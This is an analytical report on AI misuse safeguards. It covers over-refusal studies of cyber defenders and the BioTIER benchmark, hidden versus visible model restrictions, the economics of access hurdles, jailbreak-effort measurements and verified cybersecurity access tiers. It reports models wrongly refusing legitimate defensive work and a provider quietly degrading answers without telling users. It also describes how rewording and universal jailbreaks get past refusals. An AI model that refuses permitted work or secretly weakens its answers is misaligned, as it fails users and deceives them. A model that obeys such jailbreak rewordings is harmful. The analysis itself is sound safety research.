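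Neither the August announcement nor the September one reports how many harmful requests the filters miss. The closest evidence is in the June launch announcement, which reported one outside partner's test of Fable 5. The model complied with none of the harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the testers added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This is a good result against known methods, but Anthropic later loosened those filters. For Fable 5.1, the company said that neither its own tests nor outside testers' had produced evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A filter could pass that test and still miss many individual harmful requests.

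### Cyber defenders who were refused

Anthropic's figures come from the company that runs the filters. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which the data company Scale AI published in March 2026, looked at refusals from the users' side. All 2,390 of its prompts came from student defenders, so every refusal was a false positive.

Campbell and colleagues counted 291 refusals, or 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. They refused 21.8%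 of prompts in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of prompts without that claim. They refused 50% of prompts that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorisation.

Some of these percentages come from very few prompts. Based on the published rates, about 118 prompts contained an attack word, and the models refused about 36 of them. The 50% figure comes from roughly ten prompts. Roughly 110 to 140 prompts included a claim of authorisation, and the models refused 25 to 30 of them.

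The same arithmetic shows that nearly nine in ten refusals were of prompts with no attack word. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary of the research, attributes the refusals to surface vocabulary, but the paper's own analysis suggests that the AI models reacted to how close a request was in meaning to a harmful one. The researchers trained statistical models to predict which prompts would be refused. Predictions based only on attack words and claims of authorisation were little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.572, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. Telling defenders to avoid certain words would therefore help less than the headline comparison implies.

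Most of the comparisons are also observational. Students may have mentioned their authorisation when a request sounded alarming, in which case the request itself could explain the refusal. The rewording experiment described earlier is better evidence, but refusals fell by only about ten prompts. The researchers report rewording prompts that a model had refused, but they don't report resending the same prompts unchanged as a control. Because a model's answers vary, some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without rewording.

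In one of the paper's examples, a student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, every five seconds, for a competition try-out. Llama refused, then gave an outline when the researchers replaced the competition with a "cybersecurity challenge". The example is awkward for the paper's argument because an intruder would want the same tool. It shows how easily a small change of wording defeats a trained refusal at least as clearly as it shows a defender being wrongly refused.

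The labels add more uncertainty, since the researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. These included "potentially malicious", so a helpful answer that described a file this way would have counted as a refusal. That could inflate the refusal rate, especially for malware analysis. The task categories also came from keywords, and a prompt that mentioned both malware and hardening counted as malware analysis because the malware analysis rule came first.

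In a check of 200 responses, the phrase search labeled 50% as refusals, human readers labeled 35% as refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the labels. The search wrongly flagged 35 of the 100 responses it labeled as refusals and missed 5 refusals among the other 100. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But the search flagged a much smaller share of the full dataset, so if its error rates were similar there, the two kinds of error would almost cancel out and the overall rate would still be about 12%. The rates for individual tasks could be much too high or much too low.

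All three models date from 2024, so 43.8% is not an estimate of the refusal rate defenders face today. Lee's experience with Fable 5 suggests that the problem has persisted, although Fable 5's blocks came from separate classifiers and the study measured the models' own refusals. The study suggests only that models of that generation refused roughly one in eight legitimate requests from defenders, and refused more often when the work resembled an attack.

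### How over-refusal benchmarks work

Researchers measure over-refusal by writing harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, sending them to many models, and counting the refusals. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these prompts alone, so many benchmarks also include harmful prompts that a model should refuse.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier studies of over-refusal. OR-Bench (2024) compared 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. FalseReject covered 44 categories and showed that training a model to reason about a request could reduce over-refusal without making the model less safe. FORTRESS paired each attack prompt with a benign counterpart. CyberSecEval 2 measured false refusals in cybersecurity, but its challenges were invented, which is why Campbell and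 colleagues wanted prompts from a real event.

BioTIER itself applies the idea to biology. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The researchers sorted them into three sets:

- 249 "catastrophe avoidance" prompts, on subjects such as obtaining dangerous pathogens or getting round the screening of DNA orders, which a public model should refuse.
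- 149 dual-use prompts, on subjects such as general methods of virus engineering, which a model should refuse to the public but answer for verified researchers.
- 144 harmless prompts, which a model should always answer. Ten of the 24 themes in this set are close to the boundary, such as basic facts about bioweapons.

The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model can't score well by reacting to alarming words. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A response counted as a refusal if the developer's filter stopped it. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether it contained what the user asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but generic advice in place of the requested information counted as a refusal. The researchers retested four of the models on 2 July 2026.

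| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run | Risky prompts refused, July | Harmless prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not rerun | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | not rerun | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | not rerun | 98–100% |

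"Risky" here combines the first two sets. As in OR-Bench, the models that refused the most risky prompts also refused the most harmless ones. But developers do not always have to refuse more harmless prompts to refuse more risky ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the risky prompts in July than in its first run, while its rate of answering harmless ones changed by at most about two points. Nearly all its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, and none had before. Even among the strictest models, Opus 4.8 refused almost as many risky prompts as Sonnet 4.6 and answered at least ten percentage points more of the harmless ones.

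Anthropic's over-refusals were mostly close to the boundary. Its models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, which puts students and teachers at a disadvantage. The four most cautious models still answered some risky prompts, and 42–45% of those came from a single theme, which the researchers keep anonymous for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

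BioTIER's over-refusal score leaves out the legitimate users whom refusals hurt most, such as unverified virologists. If one of them asks any of the 149 dual-use questions and the model refuses, the benchmark records a success, because BioTIER assumes she can get the answer through a verified route. Where no such route exists, the score understates the burden on her. For everyone else, the score probably overstates the burden, because they seldom ask harmless questions about bioweapons.

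### What refusal counts leave out

Refusal counts can be misleading about which users a filter harms most. Someone who gives up on a project after one refusal may lose far more than someone who is refused ten times but eventually gets an answer by rewording the question.

In their methods section, Campbell and colleagues describe comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have shown whether teams that met more refusals also defended their systems less well. They report no result from that comparison. Their claim that refusals slow defenders down during an attack is reasonable, but they did not measure lost time.

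A single block can also affect the rest of a session. Anthropic explains that after Fable 5 or 5.1 switches to an Opus model, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the original request is still in the conversation, it can trigger the filter again. A user who doesn't notice the switch, or doesn't reverse it, gets weaker answers to harmless follow-up questions, and a count of blocks doesn't include those answers. The fallback model may also refuse, since it has its own safeguards. Opus 4.8, which took over blocked biology questions when Fable 5 launched, refused more than a tenth of the harmless biology prompts in BioTIER.

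Developers who build on Anthropic's API get no automatic fallback unless they set one up, so a block can stop an AI agent partway through a job. A false positive on the twentieth step of a task can waste the work done in the previous nineteen. Anthropic counted interruptions of this kind as complete failures in one of its tests, OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer.

Some blocked users switch to another tool. Campbell expects defenders to "quietly work around" the guarded ones, though the study did not ask anyone about this. In biology, BioTIER shows that an alternative would be easy to find, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. The benchmark did not check whether the answers were correct, so a blocked researcher might get worse information than the stricter model would have given her. Security rules at a hospital or power company may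 also forbid sending incident data to an unapproved service.

### Visible fallback and hidden weakening

When Fable 5 openly falls back to a weaker model, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model wrote the answer. She can reword the question, report a mistake, or take the work elsewhere. An attacker sees the same notice, learns which wording set off the filter, and still has a capable model to attack. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The damage is limited to what that weaker model can do, but a fallback gives an attacker more than a refusal would.

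The limits that Anthropic at first hid from users applied to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. The company worried that its model would speed up AI development as a whole, and it estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It disclosed them in a paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Goldman reported that researchers found them there within hours of the launch.

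The critics had different complaints. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, an objection that would apply equally if the model refused openly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the visible filters on biology and hacking as frustrating but within the company's rights, and criticised the hidden ones. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get a quietly weakened model. It is unclear whether their requests would have set off a detector aimed at large-scale training. That uncertainty is itself a harm of hiding the restriction, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had been held back or had made a mistake.

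Hidden limits also make false positives harder to measure. Users can't report errors they can't see, so outsiders had to rely on the company's claim that there were very few. A benchmark such as BioTIER would also miss some of them. Its graders would notice an answer that replaced the requested information with generalities, but they check only that the substance is present, so they would count an answer with a subtle, deliberate flaw as help.

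Hiding a restriction burdens attackers more than an open refusal in one respect. A malicious user who receives bad instructions may waste weeks on them, whereas one who sees a refusal moves on the same day. But an honest user caught by mistake may waste just as long. Hiding restrictions is therefore defensible only if the detector is almost never wrong, which outsiders can't check.

Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch, and the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) records the revision on 11 June. Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who use the API receive a reason for the refusal, according to a company notice reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed this but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI development altogether.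 The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version. By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. It gave no figures, but if the ranking is right, making the restriction visible reduced precision for a few months at most.

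## Which hurdles cost an attacker more than an honest user?

Besides filtering requests, a provider can put a hurdle in front of the model, such as a fee or an identity check, and let people decide whether getting past it is worth the trouble. Economists call this screening. It is useful when one side knows something about itself that the other side cannot observe, such as what a user intends to do with the model.

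### When a hurdle separates two groups

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are but can see their education. In his example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer, and each worker in the other is worth 2. Reaching education level y costs a worker in the first group y and a worker in the second only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level, y*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, even though education makes nobody more productive. Spence counts time and mental strain as costs, as well as money.

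Within that range, raising the requirement is wasteful. An increase from 1.1 to 1.9 raises the productive group's cost from 0.55 to 0.95 and changes nothing for the other group, which stays out at either level.

Similarly, the burden of a hurdle to using an AI model must be less than access is worth to honest users and more than it is worth to malicious users.

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, studied how governments can help the poor without attracting impostors. They showed that even a pointless burden, which they call an ordeal, can be useful. If one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10, a tedious procedure that lowers each applicant's wellbeing by 11 units deters only the second.

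A burden that is the same for everyone can screen out impostors when the intended recipients gain more by getting through. With AI misuse, the attacker often gains more. An answer might be worth $2 to a student and thousands of dollars to an extortionist, so an equal burden would drive away the student and keep the extortionist. An AI provider therefore usually needs hurdles that burden attackers more than honest users. Nichols and Zeckhauser's general rule is that restrictions must impose "substantially greater costs on impostors than on intended recipients".

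Raising a hurdle does not always make it better at separating the people it is meant to admit from those it is meant to deter. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages that were joining a cash programme for the very poor. In half of the villages, households had to travel to a site and wait to take a test of what they owned. In the others, officials chose whom to test at home and enrolled those who passed. Recipients in the villages where households had to travel were poorer, consuming 21% less per person, although only about 60% of the very poorest households there applied. Moving the site an average of 1.7 kilometres further away cut applications by about 17%, but deterred rich and poor in roughly equal proportions.

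The researchers' model suggests that the small ordeal worked because richer households expected to fail the test, so they didn't bother to apply. Similarly, a short application form for an AI model might deter attackers if they expect a real check to follow. A longer form might just deter more people, honest users as well as attackers.

### Why an identity check needs bans behind it

Suppose a false identity costs $200 and an attack is worth $5,000 to the attacker. An identity check alone does not deter him, because he can buy one identity and still come out $4,800 ahead. Now suppose the provider also monitors accounts and closes each one after 20 harmful requests. If the attack takes 1,000 such requests, he needs 50 identities, which cost $10,000, twice what the attack is worth to him. An honest user needs only the identity she already has.

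The attacker's cost is the number of requests he needs, divided by the number he can make before a ban, multiplied by the price of an identity. Changing any of these can reverse the result:

| Invented case | Identities needed | Price of each | Total cost | Does a $5,000 attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check without monitoring | 1 | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| Ban after 20 harmful requests | 50 | $200 | $10,000 | No |
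| Ban after 100 harmful requests | 10 | $200 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Ban after 20, but the attack needs only 15 | 1 | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| Ban after 20, with only a phone check | 50 | $0.30 | $15 | Yes |
| Ban after every harmful request, with only a phone check | 1,000 | $0.30 | $300 | Yes |

The phone price is realistic. Many websites check new accounts by texting a code to a phone, and sellers offer throwaway numbers to get round this check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index of the cost of doing so on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The numbers typically cost less than 30 US cents each, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). When a new account is this cheap, even quick bans hardly matter.

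Bans work best against long campaigns, because an attacker who needs only a few answers can get them before the provider closes the account. A careful attacker might also mix harmful requests with ordinary work to make each account last longer.

A limit of 20 is stricter than necessary to deter this attacker, since any limit below 40 would raise his costs above $5,000. The stricter limit also deters people whose attacks are worth up to $10,000, but it probably leads to more mistaken bans. A mistaken ban can hurt an honest user more than a correct ban hurts an attacker, because the attacker can replace his identity for $200, while the honest user has only one and may lose the service altogether. If access is worth $1,000 a year to each honest user and the provider wrongly bans one in 10,000 of them, the average loss is 10 cents per user, but each banned user loses the full $1,000.

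### How the other hurdles compare

A flat price for access fails the condition because it would have to exceed $5,000 to deter the attacker in the example, and few students or small businesses would pay that. A fee for each blocked request, like the one Anthropic charges in some categories, works better because the total rises with the number of attempts.

A waiting period deters people who act on impulse, but someone planning a months-long campaign can apply early. Incident responders would also have to apply before any emergency. People also find ways to avoid queuing. When Alatas and colleagues piloted waits of eight hours or more, villagers arranged appointment times among themselves.

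Proof of profession is the hurdle most like education in Spence's model. A virologist has already spent years earning her position for other reasons, so proving it takes her a few minutes. An impostor would have to forge the proof or spend those years himself. But this hurdle doesn't stop a malicious virologist, and a self-taught security researcher faces the same burden as an impostor.

Spence distinguishes signals, which people can acquire by spending money or effort, from indices, such as age, which they cannot choose. For most people, nationality is close to an index. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 barred foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. When a rule is based on an index, the honest people it excludes cannot qualify, however hard they try.

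Logging deters an attacker more when punishment is more likely. If it creates a 2% chance of a prison sentence that he would pay $300,000 to avoid, that is equivalent to a cost of $6,000, enough to deter the $5,000 attack. If the records lead only to a false name, the chance of prison may be close to zero. Logging and identity checks are therefore more useful together than apart, though both reduce an honest user's privacy.

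A fallback to a weaker model makes access less valuable rather than harder to get, so it separates users by what they need. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a similar method in welfare policy. If a government replaces $2,000 of a $5,000 cash grant with $2,000 worth of basic housing, poor recipients who would have spent the money on such housing anyway lose nothing. Impostors with hidden incomes want better housing, so the grant is worth less to them. Of the users described earlier, the student loses nothing, like the poor recipient, but the drug developer loses the same extra ability as the weapon maker.

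A filter mainly burdens attackers, because honest users outside fields such as cybersecurity rarely trigger it. The effort needed to defeat it depends heavily on whether attackers have to find a bypass themselves or can copy someone else's.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

The same hurdle can stop one attacker and barely inconvenience another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The tiers for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and those for time from under a day to over six months. The $10,000 cost in the identity example is out of reach for someone in the lowest money tier, affordable for a criminal group with $50,000, and trivial for a state.

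These attributes don't always go together. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell with little money but a lot of expertise and time. A high price might stop such a group, but a waiting period probably would not.

The table below gives the likely effect of each hurdle on three typical attackers. These are judgements, because nobody has measured most of them.

| Hurdle | Novice acting alone | Organised criminal group | State |
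|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Deters him if it exceeds his small budget | Treats it as a business expense | Negligible |
| Waiting time | Deters him if he is acting on impulse | Applies early | Applies early |
| Identity check | Strong if he has only his own name to use | Buys false identities | Can create convincing ones |
| Proof of profession | Strong | Must forge it or recruit a professional | Employs real professionals |
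| Logging | Strong if he fears arrest | Weak if its members are beyond the reach of police | May reveal an operation |
| Fallback | Limited, since even a weaker model may know far more than he does | Removes the extra ability it wanted | Removes the extra ability it wanted |
| Defeating a filter | Strong unless someone has published a method | Pays once and reuses the method | Has its own experts |
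| Bans | Strong if he can't replace the account | Adds a cost for each new account | Affordable, but linked accounts may expose an operation |

A tight budget can stop an attacker even if his plan would be profitable on average. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considers someone who spends $20 on each attack and succeeds once in a thousand attempts. With $10,000 to spend, he has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. After 500 failures, he also can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has overestimated his chances. A novice trying to get past a filter faces the same uncertainty, so a filter that is difficult but not impossible to defeat may still make him give up.

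Herley mainly discusses mass fraud, in which criminals screen their victims. Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot of work, and the scammer wastes it on people who recognise the scam in time. An absurd story about Nigerian millions puts off sceptical people at the start, and the scammer loses few real victims because the most gullible people reply anyway.

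Attacking everyone in a group is profitable only if the share of people who would become victims exceeds C/(G+C), where C is the cost of each attempt and G is the net gain from each victim. Suppose that corresponding with one person takes $20 of labour and a victim hands over $2,000. G is then $1,980, so more than 1% of the group must be potential victims for the scam to be profitable. If an AI model wrote the messages and cut the cost to $2, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and scammers could profit from groups that had been too sceptical to be worth targeting. A safeguard that kept the cost near $20 would protect those groups, even if the scam were still possible.

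Criminal groups can also share costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks* (Garg and Dev, 2024) predicts that a few large criminal organisations could come to sell AI tools to many smaller gangs. If one of them spent $10,000 on defeating a filter and had 100 customers, the cost would be $100 per customer. The cost of bans is harder to share, because each customer's harmful requests get more accounts banned.

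States are the hardest attackers to price out. A state may worry more about leaving evidence of its targets and methods with a foreign company than about any fee. But it also has the best alternatives to that company's model, since it can hire experts to run one on its own computers.

### Measuring the effort of getting past a filter

Government testers estimate an attacker's effort by timing experts. For the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) posed as attackers and searched two leading models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. In tests on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second model's safeguards took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method.

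That is a large improvement, but seven hours is not much for an organised attacker. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, that time would cost $1,400, well below the $5,000 value of the attack in the earlier example. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. It also notes that its tests measure whether the model complies, not whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

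The 40-fold increase doesn't apply to AI models generally. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and basic, widely available methods worked on some recent models. The same model could be much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance in one set of tests. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

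Estimates of how many expert hours a jailbreak takes can also become outdated quickly. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, the attacker's cost depends less on expert labour and more on computing power and the number of accounts lost.

Time to success also leaves out what the attacker gains. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it proposed in June 2026 and was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, has four criteria. Each criterion corresponds to part of the attacker's calculation:

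- Capability gain, the comparison with existing tools described earlier, sets the most that a rational attacker would pay for the jailbreak.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same jailbreak works. A method that costs $1,400 to find adds $1,400 to the cost of an attack if he can use it once, but only $14 if he can use it for 100 attacks.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. Skilled prompting and repeated attempts add to the cost of every use, and each failed attempt may bring a ban closer.
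- Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique. Finding a new method may take an expert days, while copying a published one costs almost nothing.

The jailbreak that led to June's export controls would score low on capability gain, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. A criminal therefore had no reason to spend even an hour bypassing Fable 5's filter to get it.

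The criteria rate weaknesses in the filter and do not directly cover an attacker's risk of being identified or banned. A broad, well-known jailbreak could therefore receive a high rating and still be difficult to use on a service that closed accounts quickly and made identities hard to replace.

### Why substitution limits the cost

A provider cannot make an attacker pay more than he would lose by switching to another model. Suppose the attack in the example is certain to succeed with the leading model but has a 60% chance with an open-weight model. The attack is then worth $3,000 on average with the open model. If running that model costs $500, he expects to make $2,500, compared with $5,000 from the leading model without hurdles. He will therefore spend up to $2,500 getting past the leading model's hurdles, and switch if they cost more.

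In this case, the $10,000 barrier of identities and bans costs him only $2,500, and he still attacks. The barrier helps somewhat, because the attack now fails 40% of the time. But once the barrier costs more than $2,500, making it stricter doesn't affect him further and can only burden honest users more. The same waste occurs in Spence's model when the employer demands more education than is needed to separate the groups.

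The easiest substitute may be another company's model, since AISI found that safeguards vary considerably between companies. Those companies can strengthen their safeguards later. With an open-weight model, however, users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Open-weight models are also catching up. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months on hacking tests in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model from June, to be similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Running costs are unlikely to deter anyone. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude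 Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The gap was much larger for the most difficult attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a Chinese model shortly before its planned open-weight release. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But in a separate set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit, while leading US models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In July, a criminal who wanted to attack a small, poorly defended company therefore had a usable substitute. Someone who needed a full exploit for a harder target would have lost much more by switching, so a provider could burden him much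 more.

Developers of open-weight models can make it harder for attackers to use those models in place of safeguarded ones by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this was effective and selective in protein models, but that further training by someone else might undo the protection.

Hurdles can also be worthwhile even if they only delay attackers. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can use it. If an open-weight model will match a closed one in six months, strict hurdles on the closed model can keep the capability from attackers only until then. Software companies can use those months to find and fix the flaws that the open model would help attackers exploit.

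## How do verified access tiers work in cybersecurity?

An access tier combines several of these hurdles, usually an identity check, proof of profession, logging and the threat of losing access. Anthropic and OpenAI both run tiers for security workers and expanded them several times during 2026. In May 2025, Ee and co-authors at IAPS published a general plan for such schemes, which they called differential access.

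### Deciding who gets a capability

Under the plan, a developer can promote access to a capability, manage it, or deny it by default. Promoting access suits low-risk capabilities and means releasing them openly, sometimes also subsidising defenders who adopt them. Managing access means giving vetted defenders more access than the public gets. Denying access by default means making exceptions only for a select few. Ee and co-authors reserve this for extreme cases, such as a model that would give a poorly funded gang the hacking skills of a state.

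To choose an approach, the developer first scores the model in several areas of hacking, such as finding flaws or avoiding detection, on a UK AISI scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer uses the highest score, so a model that scored 2 in one area and 5 in another would count as a 5. The developer then considers how securely each group of defenders could handle the model, and how many other people depend on that group. A cloud provider might qualify for a model that the developer would withhold from a small shop. If open models can already do the same things, restricting access mainly deprives defenders, and promoting access makes more sense.

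Safeguards can limit what a model will do for the public, so a developer can give different users different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic does this by offering Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users.

Ee and co-authors acknowledge that the score is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how easily attackers could adopt the model and how much damage they could do. The criteria also favour defenders who are already strong. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets with few security staff, so they would rank low on their ability to handle a powerful model. The plan addresses this by giving priority to software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects such organisations indirectly. In a 2026 Lawfare article, Ee and co-authors complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete strategy for turning access into better defences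 where the need was greatest.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Anyone can still use those models to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. The programme is for professionals whose other work the safeguards block. It previously had one tier, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. In October 2026, Anthropic merged the two and created three tiers.

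Two of the tiers involve penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A red team here is a group that plays the attacker against an organisation's defences. The table gives the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
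| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
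| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand | None |

All three tiers include Anthropic's strongest models, so a higher tier mainly allows riskier tasks. Every tier still bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the ordinary biology filter still applies to verified users.

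Every applicant has to prove their identity and describe their security work. Individuals need a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply a legal name, address and registration number. The Red Team tier requires evidence that offensive security is part of the applicant's work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Applicants for the Specialized tier must list what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

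Passing these checks does not guarantee access. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. The company is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on or repurpose it.

The tiers also have security requirements, because someone who steals a verified account gets its permissions. Defense members must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, their second factor must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. Red Team members must use company accounts and company-controlled devices, restrict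 outgoing network traffic and run background checks on staff. Specialized members must also use single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on the organisation to attest that it complies.

Members must also let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review automated warnings. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with nothing stored. Anthropic also plans to let eligible members keep logs in their own cloud accounts. The exemption protects confidential security work, but it removes a layer of monitoring from users whose filters are already loose, so preventing misuse depends more on the original vetting.

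Some defenders can benefit from a model's cybersecurity capabilities without joining an access tier. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that direct access to a model carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer it. A product that runs Mythos in the background and returns only a patch or an alert gives that user much less to misuse. Anthropic's code scanner works this way, and so will some partners' tools. This approach could help a hospital that has nobody qualified to use Mythos directly, though it wouldn't help a researcher who needs to explore an unusual flaw.

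### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 as a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals, and security teams could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced further tiers and an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code.

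OpenAI said then that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. But passing an identity check has not been enough to get into the top tier, and by November 2026 individuals could no longer apply for it directly.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. It switches off the separate filters that screen security requests, but the model keeps its trained refusals. Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and adds models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

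OpenAI compared the access levels on requests for advanced offensive help, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference for Sol because the model itself still refused. Blue is not meant for this kind of work, so the test doesn't show how useful it is for its intended purpose. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for everyday defensive requests.

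A high completion rate is good only if the user is honest. One of OpenAI's sample prompts is a request for a macOS program that bypasses the system's password store and decrypts cookies from the Chrome browser. A red team could use the program to test a company's laptops, and a thief could use it to take over accounts. OpenAI compared four combinations of model and access level, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red access complied.

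By 30 November 2026, the tiers also differed in which general-purpose models they loosened, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
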